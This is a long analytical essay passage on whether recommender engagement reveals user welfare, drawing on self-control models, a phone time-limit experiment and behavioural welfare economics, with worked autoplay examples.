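Suppose Ana opens the video service at eleven at night, meaning to watch one lecture and go to bed. At one in the morning she is still watching match highlights, and the next day she wishes she had stopped. She had a preference before she saw the layout, and she acted against it. Economists call this a self-control problem, in which people consume more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. A service that bases its recommendations only on this session will treat her viewing as evidence that she loves highlights and offer her more.

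*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the paper's mathematical model tries to make users as well off as possible, but it can only see how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how the platform interprets behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit.

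### Two systems in one session

In the model, two decision-makers share control of a user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The user works through a stream of items, such as videos or posts, and four numbers determine how the session goes:

- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
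- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2's interest continues.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the user loses system 2 interest. It contains at least one item, after which it starts over with probability q and otherwise ends. Its expected length L therefore satisfies L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q). Each item adds v to the user's utility and subtracts W.

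When her interest runs out, she would like to leave, but she can do so only when system 1 lets go. With probability p she consumes another item and then faces the same situation again. The expected length M of this second phase satisfies M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). These items are worth nothing to system 2, and each still costs W. Adding the two phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),
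expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees both phases, so the user stays away if the net utility is negative. The table shows examples with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length (items) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong impulsive pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most pull she will tolerate | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
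| Longer-lasting interest | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest, less value per item | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Three of these sessions last ten items, but their net utilities are 0, 10 and 4. The platform therefore cannot determine from session length alone which kind of content it is offering.

If the platform makes its content more moreish while v and q stay the same, sessions grow longer until p reaches 5/6. If p rises any further, the user quits. The platform's data would show engagement rising steadily and then suddenly collapsing. A platform that raised p for as long as sessions kept lengthening would stop at 5/6, where its users gain nothing.

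The last row of the table shows that engagement can be misleading even when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching because it spreads over ten videos what could have been explained in one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item.

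Moreishness can be good for users, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8. The user's net utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, when a session lasts about six items. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, when a session lasts between 14 and 15 items. Pursuing engagement would therefore help users at first but eventually leave them with no net benefit.

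### Clues beyond session length

A platform could learn more by also counting how many people use it. Suppose half of its users have W = 1 and the other half have better things to do, with W = 1.5. Under the values in the table's first row, the second group quits once p passes 5/8. If the platform raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, its average session grows from 6.5 items to 9, which a team looking only at the remaining users' sessions would report as a success. But half of its users leave, so total viewing falls by about 31%.

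Design changes can also provide evidence. A reminder to take a break gives system 2 a chance to regain control, so if many viewers leave as soon as they see one, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay should do the opposite and raise p. Consistent with this, sessions in the Netflix experiment were shorter with autoplay off. But a viewer who only mildly wants another episode may stop if she has to press a button, even if no impulse is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest user surveys as another check, and accept that data alone cannot show how a design change affected p.

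Users might also try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses a model in which system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation and system 1 decides how long the user stays. Suppose a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If the singer holds her for 20 minutes and calm music for 5, an algorithm that maximises minutes will keep recommending the singer unless she accepts those recommendations less than a quarter of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali shows that users who don't plan far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal instead. A button that lets users signal disinterest with a little extra effort, such as one more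 click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

### Evidence on self-control

The model describes a possibility, and an experiment on phone use gives some idea of its extent in practice. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps at the start.

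The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When a limit ran out, the app closed, and most people in the group could not reopen it at once. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78% of the group still had limits strict enough to restrict their usual use. On average, people in the group would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They would have had no reason to pay for a restriction if their use had matched what they wanted.

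Another randomly assigned treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is habit-forming, meaning that using an app more today makes a person want to use it more later.

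These results can be combined to estimate the strength of temptation. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by about 0.93 hours a day, so reducing use by one hour a day would take a price of about $2.68 an hour. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) a day, as much as a price of 2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed all temptation, temptation must increase use as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour. Habit roughly doubles the effect in the long run, because extra use in one period leads to more in the next. In the final estimate, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

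The 22-minute estimate is more certain than the 48-minute one, which depends on the model of habit. That model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as old habits fade, but the effect shrank slightly. People with limits also shifted about half of the saved time to other apps on their phones. However, most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave estimates higher than 31%.

At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for about a quarter of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that treated all long sessions as unwanted would therefore misjudge many of its users.

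Reducing use had only small effects on reported well-being. The payments raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though people had reduced their use of the apps for six weeks at most.

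People can also overuse a platform and still benefit greatly from it, as in the table's second row, where the user stays for four items too many but still gains from her visit. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. They warn that the experiment took place before the boom in short videos, so the size of the problem may have changed.

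The brief distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones. Both lengthen sessions, but a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg's testimony found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction to inform such cases, because time spent does not show which kind of feature a company has built.

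### Return visits as a signal of utility

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to open the app, which suggests measuring whether people come back rather than how long they stay. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They assume that a session can bring a user back for two reasons. Impulse makes her more likely to return soon afterwards, but this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

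In their model, a user's rate of visits at any moment is a constant, μ, plus a contribution from each earlier visit:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s),

where s is the time since that visit. The number a₁ measures how strongly the session's content appealed to impulse, and a₂ how useful it was. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade, and b₁ is larger. With b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, the values in most of the researchers' tests, the effect of impulse falls to 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time, while the effect of usefulness falls only to 37%.

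The service can then compare what happens after different sessions. If people return several times within hours of watching celebrity gossip but no more than usual after that, the gossip gets a high a₁. If lectures bring them back over the following weeks, the lectures get a high a₂, and the service should recommend more of them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both numbers can be learned from enough data if the two effects fade at different speeds and some other conditions hold. One condition is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, which isn't true of real feeds whenever they adapt to her earlier visits.

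The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. It recovered the users' two sets of tastes, and its recommendations achieved the highest possible utility. Recommendations based on both sets of tastes together, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half as much utility when the two sets conflicted even slightly. The method could not separate the two sets of tastes when both effects faded at the same speed. These tests show that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether people actually behave that way.

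The phone experiment gives some reason to doubt that the influence of impulsive use fades quickly, because a three-week change in use still had an effect up to six weeks after the payments stopped. More than 70% of participants also said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which does not sound like a system 2 decision. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, but they cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, even if the model is only roughly right.

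Return visits may also become less informative once a company tries to increase them. Companies already do this because users who keep coming back typically bring more growth and revenue. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes such work at Pinterest. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session so moreish that impulse alone brings people back.

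Other remedies were still being tested in simulation in 2026. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) paired a program that encourages use with one that discourages long sessions. This reduced addiction-like behaviour among simulated users, although in an earlier version many users left entirely. The researchers could tell which users were better off because they had decided beforehand which states of the simulation were healthy, but a real platform has no such list of healthy states.

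### When there is no considered preference to recover

All of these repairs prioritise system 2. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which proposes a recommender that favours enriching content over tempting content, says this is a choice of which "self" to serve, not paternalism. Philosophers dispute whether the considered self deserves that priority. Even if it does, the repairs work only if the considered self already has preferences and those preferences stay the same when the platform changes what it shows.

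A person with inconsistent preferences has a considered ranking and acts against it. Ana, for example, wanted to be asleep by midnight, and would have wanted this whichever video came first. A person with constructed preferences may have no such ranking to act against, as on the evening when Ana opened the feed with nothing in mind and so had no plan to override.

Much of the evidence for constructed preferences has little to do with impulse. People put a higher price on a bet they had just rejected than on the one they had chosen, and physicians' choice of cancer treatment depended on whether they read the chances of survival or of death. Neither group was giving in to temptation. Both of their answers may have come from system 2, so giving system 2 more control would not settle which answer to use.

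The model of Kleinberg and colleagues can show why removing impulsive pull is not enough when a feed shapes its user's tastes. Suppose a service has removed all impulsive pull, so that p = 0, and keeps W = 1 and q = 0.8. It can build its feed around lectures or around highlights. After some time with the lecture feed, Ana would value lectures at 2 and highlights at 1.2. After the same time with the highlights feed instead, she would value highlights at 2 and lectures at 1.2. With the tastes she gets from the lecture feed, lectures give her a net utility of (2 − 1)/0.2 = 5 and highlights give her 1. With the tastes she gets from the highlights feed, highlights give her 5 and lectures give her 1. The service therefore cannot use the formula to determine which feed is better for her, even though it has completely solved her self-control problem.

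Return visits would not help either. If each feed gives Ana a lasting taste for what it shows, she will keep coming back to whichever one she is given, and Agarwal and colleagues' method will count both as useful. Methods that correct for constructed preferences can fail in the same way for people with self-control problems. A service could average a smoker's purchases over every possible shop layout and still conclude that he wants to smoke.

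It is unclear which problem the phone experiment measured. Its survey told participants that "some people say they use their smartphone too much" and that others were happy with their use. It then asked those who said they used theirs too much by what percentage they would ideally have reduced their use, which invited them to start from their actual use. The survey later encouraged people to set limits that matched the use they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had smaller effects without this guidance. If so, the measured strength of people's considered preference depends partly on how the researchers helped them express it. People may also have set strict limits because using a phone less is easy to defend to others, much as the prominence effect would predict.

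Still, most participants kept their limits for weeks after the surveys ended, and those who set stricter limits also tended to value the feature more and report more signs of addiction. This is evidence that many of them had a fairly stable wish to use the apps less, and weaker evidence that they had a particular number of minutes in mind. The researchers doubt that even this wish is common among teenagers, who may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about social media and so may show little interest in limits.

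The same person can act against one preference and have no settled preference about something else. Ana may firmly want to stop watching at midnight but have no settled view about what to watch before then. A time limit would help her stop, but it would give the service no reason to rank lectures above highlights.

An experiment could help to distinguish preferences people already held from those the question helped to create. Allcott and colleagues asked everyone how much they would change their actual use. Researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen half to start from zero and say how many minutes a day they would want to add. If both halves set similar limits and then struggled to keep them, that would be good evidence that people had a considered preference before they were asked. If the half that started from zero set much lower limits, the question would have helped to create the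 preference that the limits were meant to protect.

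## Welfare criteria that allow for frames

Ana's choices conflict when she watches lectures under one layout and match highlights under another, even if neither choice is a lapse of self-control. Economists have tried to draw conclusions about welfare from such choices while still using choice as the measure. The most cautious proposal is to rank two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict.

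### Unambiguous choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", its term for a frame. If a person never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options, she unambiguously chooses x over y, and Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y for her welfare. If she sometimes picks x when y is available and sometimes picks y when x is available, they leave the pair unranked.

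To separate options from frames, they imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. When the person chooses and what number she has just seen are circumstances of her own act of choosing, so each belongs to the frame. They treat hunger differently, as a state of the person that affects what is good for her.

Suppose someone would pay at most $8 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and at most $20 after seeing a high one, and no other frame pushes her outside that range. At $5 she buys whichever number she has seen, so buying is better for her. At $25 she never buys, so not buying is better for her. At prices between $8 and $20 she buys only after seeing the high number, so the criterion does not rank the two options. An analyst can still say that a bottle at $5 gains her between $3 and $15, but cannot narrow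 that range.

This matters less when the frame is weaker. If the anchor raised her price only from $10 to $10.70, about the ratio in the Amsterdam wine experiment, the criterion would rank nearly everything. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies shrink.

### Why the ranking has no cycles

A ranking that puts the lecture above the highlights, the highlights above the cat clip and the cat clip above the lecture is useless for judging welfare, because every option has a better one. Unambiguous choice cannot produce such a circle. If it did, Ana could pick none of the three videos when all were on offer, because each would be ruled out by another. Yet she always picks something (closing the app can count as an option). The same argument applies to longer circles.

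The proof requires Ana's choice from the full set. If an analyst has seen her choose only between pairs, her choices may well form a cycle. Once he learns that she picks the lecture from all three, he can no longer say that she never picks the lecture when the cat is available, so the cycle breaks. The lecture still ranks above the highlights, and the highlights above the cat, but the lecture and the cat are unranked, so the relation is not always transitive. Any finite set still contains at least one option with nothing ranked above it.

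Bernheim and Rangel also show that no rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. Suppose a rule ranks lectures above highlights even though Ana once picked highlights when a lecture was available. The rule then implies she could have done better on that occasion.

An option can even count as one of the best in a set from which the person never picks it. In an example based loosely on a well-known experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Neither the strawberry jam nor leaving with nothing ranks above the other, so either might be best for her. Similarly, a user who scrolls past a hundred titles and closes the app has not shown that she would rather watch nothing than any one of them.

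### A definition of welfare, not a measurement

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice instead of treating choice as evidence of something else. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains why with the example of a man who must split money with a partner. He always divides it equally because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole sum, since he would have the money without the guilt. But his choices cannot reveal this, because he would also feel guilty if he chose to let someone else impose the unequal split. If a person's well-being can depend on the circumstances in which he chooses, even perfectly consistent choices do not establish what makes him better off.

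Bernheim lists several reasons for deferring to choice anyway: it may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or respect for choice may matter in itself. Only the first supports a platform's claim that its users are better off. The other two are reasons to let people have what they choose, whether or not it is good for them.

Bernheim's later paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) gives the approach a different basis. He assumes that people aim to benefit themselves when they choose, and that each person is the best judge of her own well-being when she is correctly informed. He refers to judgments rather than preferences to avoid assuming that a "true preference" exists before the person makes up her mind. His version therefore fits constructed preferences better than most theories do, although well-informed judgments may still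 conflict.

### Discarding mistaken choices

When the criterion leaves too much unranked, an analyst can discard some of the choices. Pairs that were already ranked stay ranked, and more pairs may become ranked. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood what the options were. In their example, a man picks x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor finds that he is blind, the choice of x is the better guide to his welfare. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which does not show that they want to be run over.

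Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made under unsound conditions and contradicts the person's choices under sound ones. Evidence that the conditions were unsound might come from neuroscience or from a simple test of what the person knew. Suppose the film service renews memberships through a pre-ticked box, and a survey shows that many customers did not know their cards would be charged. The service could reasonably discard those renewals and look at what the same customers do when the charge is clearly stated.

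Autoplay is a harder case because a viewer who lets the next episode start usually knows what is about to happen and how to stop it. She may not have been paying attention, and Bernheim and Rangel count inattention, faulty memory and poor forecasts among the possible grounds for discarding a choice. But nobody considers every title in a catalogue of thousands, so a strict standard of attention would disqualify almost every choice on the service. Someone has to decide how much attention is enough, and users' choices do not settle that.

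The same difficulty arises when someone picks one thing a day in advance and another in the moment. Some economists trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone are not enough to settle which view is right. Including both choices leaves the options unranked, and discarding either requires judging which state of mind should count.

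When a person decides for herself, for example by turning autoplay off in her settings, she still chooses at a particular time and under a particular frame. Counting that choice alongside her others can only leave the ranking unchanged or make it less complete. Giving it priority assumes that choices made at a distance are the better guide, which was the point in dispute.

An analyst cannot simply follow the more common choice either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one can invent endless variations on a frame, so there is no natural way to count them, and that people may decide best under a rare frame. On a platform, the most common choice also depends on which frame the company shows most often.

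Philosophers and economists have proposed other tests, which give different results. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, compares a test that counts choices that stay the same across contexts with one that counts choices that follow rational deliberation. If a person's choice of snack varies, the first test can't determine which snack is better for her, while the second requires evidence about how she reached each choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that discarding impaired choices ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree. They may not agree, since even an attentive viewer may respond to the order of the videos.

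Bernheim and Rangel's best answer to the objection is that an analyst can label disputed situations "provisionally suspect" and report whether the conclusions change when she includes them. Readers can then see how much the conclusions depend on the value judgment, although this procedure does not remove it.

### Modelling how the frame works

An analyst who knows why a frame changes behaviour may be able to resolve conflicts that unambiguous choice leaves open. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) describes a choice problem as a set of options A and a frame f. Bernheim and Rangel independently developed a similar framework, but Salant and Rubinstein focus more on the procedure that turns A and f into a choice. They argue that an analyst who ignores this procedure may lose most of the useful information.

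In one example, a consumer multiplies the appeal of each product by the number of advertisements for it and picks the one with the highest result. Suppose film A has an appeal of 6 and film B an appeal of 2. With one advertisement each, she picks A, but with four for B and one for A, she picks B, since 4 × 2 is more than 6. Enough advertising can make any film win, so she never unambiguously chooses one over another. But an analyst who knows the procedure can still learn a good deal about the films' relative appeal. If A has one advertisement, and the consumer picks B when it has four but not when it has two, B must have between a quarter and half the appeal of A.

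Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, turn this idea into a method for judging welfare. They assume that a person has one underlying ranking that reflects her welfare, and that some mental process distorts it differently in different frames. The analyst specifies the process and then looks for rankings that could have produced all the person's observed choices.

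One of their cases is easy to adapt to a feed. Suppose Ana's feed lists a lecture, a cat clip and match highlights, always in that order, though some may be missing. On Mondays she picks the highlights if they are there, and otherwise the lecture. On Fridays she picks the lecture if it is there, and otherwise the highlights. Under unambiguous choice, the lecture and the highlights both rank above the cat clip, but neither ranks above the other.

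Now suppose that Ana goes down the list and takes the first video that is good enough, with standards that vary from day to day. If nothing is good enough, she goes back and takes the best. On Monday she passes over the lecture, so it is not good enough that day. The highlights are either good enough or the best of a poor selection, and in both cases she must like them more than the lecture. On Friday her standards are lower and she stops at the lecture before reaching the highlights, so her choice is no evidence that she likes the lecture more. The only underlying ranking that fits both days puts the highlights first, the lecture second and the cat third.

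The conclusion depends on the assumed process. Another analyst might think that Ana is tired on Mondays and gives in to the highlights, in which case she really prefers the lecture. Her choices fit this explanation equally well.

A model can even lead an analyst to reject a preference that a person expresses every time. Suppose someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. The analyst assumes that anyone who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything between them in the true ranking. Rubinstein and Salant show that the true ranking must then be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, both of which put a above b. An analyst would need very strong support for such a model before using it to overrule a user.

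Bernheim doubts that such support will often be available. An analyst who builds a model of this kind has to make assumptions about what people care about, whether their judgments are consistent with one another, and how those judgments lead to actions. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating a ranking inferred from choices as a measure of well-being, even when it accounts for the choices perfectly.

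### When each person sees only one frame

Both approaches work best with data on one person's choices under several frames, but companies and governments often have data on many people who each saw a single frame. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what such data can establish about a group's preferences.

Take an invented example. A video service turns autoplay on for a random half of its users, and records whether each user watches another episode. With autoplay on, 80% do, and with it off, 30% do. Goldin and Reck's method requires four assumptions:

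- Whether a user prefers to watch or stop does not depend on the autoplay setting.
- The users in the two groups are otherwise alike, which random assignment ensures on average.
- Anyone who would do the same thing under both settings prefers what she does.
- Autoplay never makes anyone less likely to watch.

Under the last assumption, the 30% who watch without autoplay would also watch with it, and the 20% who stop with autoplay on would also stop with it off. The remaining 50% follow the frame, watching only when autoplay is on.

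| | Would stop with autoplay off | Would watch with autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop with autoplay on | 20% | 0% |
| Would watch with autoplay on | 50% | 30% |

The service cannot tell who all the consistent users are, but it knows that they make up half of the total. The share of them who prefer watching is

30% / (30% + 20%) = 60%.

The share of all users who prefer watching lies between 30%, if everyone who follows the frame would rather stop, and 80%, if they would all rather watch. A larger trial would estimate these limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together. If some of the people who follow the frame have no preference at all, part of the range reflects preferences that do not exist. Goldin and Reck note that someone who takes this view of inconsistent choosers should use only the 60% figure for consistent choosers.

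### If the assumptions fail

The third assumption is the hardest to defend for a video service. A viewer who presses the button for another episode at one in the morning and regrets it the next day watches under both settings, so the method counts her as preferring to watch. If this is true of a third of those who always watch, only 20% of all users watch consistently and prefer it. The share of consistent users who prefer watching then falls from 60% to 40%, so most of them prefer not to watch. Goldin and Reck state that their method corrects only for the frame the researcher varied, not for a bias that operates under every frame.

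The fourth assumption can also fail, because a countdown might remind some viewers of the time and make them stop. If so, fewer users are consistent than the service estimates, and at least 60% of the consistent users prefer watching. The possible range for the share of all users who prefer watching widens to between 10% and 100%.

Other frames are more likely to affect different people in opposite directions. Suppose a service tests two thumbnails for the same film, and 55% of users click on each. As many as 45% could click only on the first and another 45% only on the second, leaving 10% who would click on both. If none of the users whose choice depends on the thumbnail really want the film, 90% of users would rather skip it, even though a majority would click on each thumbnail.

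### Learning about the people who follow the frame

The service can give one figure for all users only if it knows how people who follow the frame differ from those who do not. Those who follow it may barely care whether they watch another episode, and their preferences could lean either way.

The simplest approach is to compare similar people. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that half of the users have to get up early. Among these early risers, 70% watch with autoplay on and 10% with it off, so 10/(10 + 30) = 25% of the consistent users prefer watching. Among the other users, 90% watch with autoplay on and 50% with it off, so the share is 50/(50 + 10) = 83%. If users who follow the frame have the same preferences as consistent users in their own group, about 54% of all users prefer watching. This is lower than the original estimate of 60% because early risers are less often consistent,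 so they counted for too little in that estimate.

Researchers can also use what Goldin and Reck call a "decision quality instrument", which changes how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they prefer. They suggest time pressure or the complexity of the choice as examples. The video service might add a clear question with equally large buttons for watching and stopping, and apply the default if the user doesn't answer. If 65% then watch with autoplay on and 35% with it off, the share of consistent users rises from 50% to 70%. The share who watch without autoplay has risen by 5 percentage points, so a quarter of the 20% of users who have become consistent prefer watching. The possible share of all users who prefer watching narrows to between 35% and 65%.

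That result would suggest that people who follow autoplay mostly want to stop, though it applies directly only to those whom the question affected. The question must also be neutral, because if it made people feel guilty about watching, it would be another frame.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to pensions at a large American health-care and insurance company. New employees originally had to opt in to the company's pension plan, but in 1998 the company began enrolling them unless they opted out. Participation was 49% under the old system and 86% under the new one. On Goldin and Reck's four assumptions, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol was between 49% and 86%.

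Comparing employees of similar age, pay, sex and race gave an estimate that 75% of employees wanted a pension. A model in which people stick with the default when they have little at stake gave an estimate of 69%. The conclusion that most employees wanted a pension is therefore fairly secure, but the exact share depends on why people stay with defaults. It also depends on the assumption that employees who never enrol are acting on their real preferences and not on impatience.

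### What a platform would have to record

All of these methods require more data than engagement totals. A service would need to record the frame alongside each choice, and usually the options the user did not take.

| Method | Records needed | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice (Bernheim and Rangel) | The same user's choices between the same options under different frames, including everything else on offer | For the refinement, tests or surveys showing which choices rested on a misunderstanding |
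| Distorted preferences (Rubinstein and Salant) | The same user's choices under different frames, with details such as the order of the items | Evidence that users follow the assumed procedure, such as how far they looked down the page |
| Consistent users (Goldin and Reck) | One choice per user, the frame that user saw, and how the service assigned it | Reasons to think the frame pushes everyone the same way, and users' characteristics or a second experiment to say anything precise about the whole population |

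Most large services already run the randomised tests that Goldin and Reck's method requires, so they could apply the method to a single default, such as autoplay or a pre-ticked box, without much new data. The other methods are harder to apply because people seldom face exactly the same choice twice. For example, deciding whether to rewatch an episode is a different choice from deciding whether to watch it for the first time.

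### Many frames, personal frames and changing tastes

The unambiguous choice criterion works better in a laboratory with two or three frames than in a feed with thousands. As Rubinstein and Salant note, the ranking tends to become less complete as the data grow, because each new frame is another chance for choices to conflict. Applied literally to clicks, the criterion also makes no allowance for slips. If Ana prefers lectures but taps the wrong video 1% of the time, the chance that she makes no slip in 500 choices is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A service that allowed a few exceptions would have to decide how many, and would again be relying on how often each option is chosen.

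Goldin and Reck's consistent users also become a smaller and less typical group when there are many frames. Someone who makes the same choice whatever the order, thumbnail, countdown and displayed rating probably has unusually strong views about that choice.

Personalisation undermines the comparison between groups. Suppose nobody responds to autoplay, but the service turns it on mainly for people it expects to keep watching. If 80% of users with autoplay on and 30% of those with it off like to watch another episode, the service will record the same figures as in the invented trial. It would conclude that half of its users follow the frame and that 60% of the rest prefer watching. In fact, everyone is consistent, and 55% prefer watching if the groups are equal in size. The service can avoid this error by continuing to assign the setting at random, either for some users or among users with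 the same recorded characteristics.

Random assignment does not help if the frame changes what people want later. After months of autoplay, some users may have acquired a taste for watching several episodes in a row. Goldin and Reck's first assumption then fails, because the setting itself has made preferences differ between the groups. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* makes a related criticism of both Bernheim and Rangel's approach and Salant and Rubinstein's, arguing that a frame can matter for welfare even though the person cannot control it when she chooses.

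Ana's lecture and highlights feeds, each of which gave her a taste for what it showed, raise the same problem. If the service treats the feed as a frame, her choices conflict and the two kinds of video remain unranked. The service could instead treat her acquired taste as a state that affects what is good for her, as Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger. Lectures would then be better for her after the lecture feed, and highlights after the highlights feed, but her choices would not show which taste the service should have given her.

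## Is there a true preference behind the frames?

If a feed can give Ana a taste for whatever it shows her, her clicks may seem to tell the service nothing about her welfare. A careful sceptic would argue for something more modest:

1. Engagement is evidence of welfare only if it tracks welfare-relevant preferences.
2. Welfare-relevant preferences do not depend on irrelevant features of presentation, such as the order of a list.
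3. Much engagement does depend on such features.
4. So much engagement is weak evidence of welfare.

### Why engagement has to track preferences

The first premise is false as a general claim. An app for people recovering from knee surgery can treat completed exercises as evidence of better health, whatever its users prefer. A session at four in the morning is evidence of lost sleep. But the premise applies to anyone who defends a feed by saying that it gives people what they want.

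Khosrowi and Beck argue that most research on recommender systems relies on this defence without an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They link this gap to several problems, including self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a service predicts that Ana will like jazz and puts a jazz video first, and she clicks on it because it is first. The prediction counts as accurate, but the click is little evidence that she likes jazz. They call for philosophers, economists and computer scientists to work out the missing theory together.

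In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi trace the field's methods to welfare economics. They object that researchers who treat recommendation as predicting preferences neglect where those preferences come from and how easily they change. They favour designs that also count the interests of artists, sellers and society, but such designs don't settle which of a user's own preferences should count.

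A scoring formula shows how the gap affects practice. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version of the kind that social media feeds use, where P stands for a predicted probability:

Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

A post loses one point for a 10% chance of being clickbait and gains one back for a 10% chance of being shared. The positive terms reward predicted behaviour, but the last term penalises posts that people do click on, so whoever wrote it had decided that some clicks are a poor guide to value. The penalty may protect either users or the platform's reputation. Without a theory of which preferences matter, nobody can say whether 10 is the right weight for the penalty, or why clickbait deserves one and a post about a celebrity quarrel does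 not.

### Preferences that began with a frame

The second premise is ambiguous. If the service reorders Ana's feed today, her choice between the lecture and the highlights changes immediately. By contrast, a man who discovered his favourite band ten years ago because it was at the top of a playlist now searches for it by name and plays it wherever it appears. An accident of presentation caused his preference, but a different presentation would no longer change it.

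The premise is plausible for preferences like Ana's, which switch with the frame. But if it also excluded preferences like the man's, it would exclude many friendships and careers, since these often begin when two people happen to sit next to each other. The sceptic therefore has to show that engagement would change if the frame did, not just that a frame once influenced it.

Some choices depend on how the options are presented, and others reflect a stable preference. In the search-engine experiment, many Google users stayed with Bing simply because it had become their default, while others would not leave Google even for money.

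### Weak evidence is still evidence

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana would be better off watching another episode, and that her behaviour depends on autoplay as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Chance she watches if watching is better for her | Chance she watches if stopping is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay on | 90% | 70% |
| Autoplay off | 60% | 10% |

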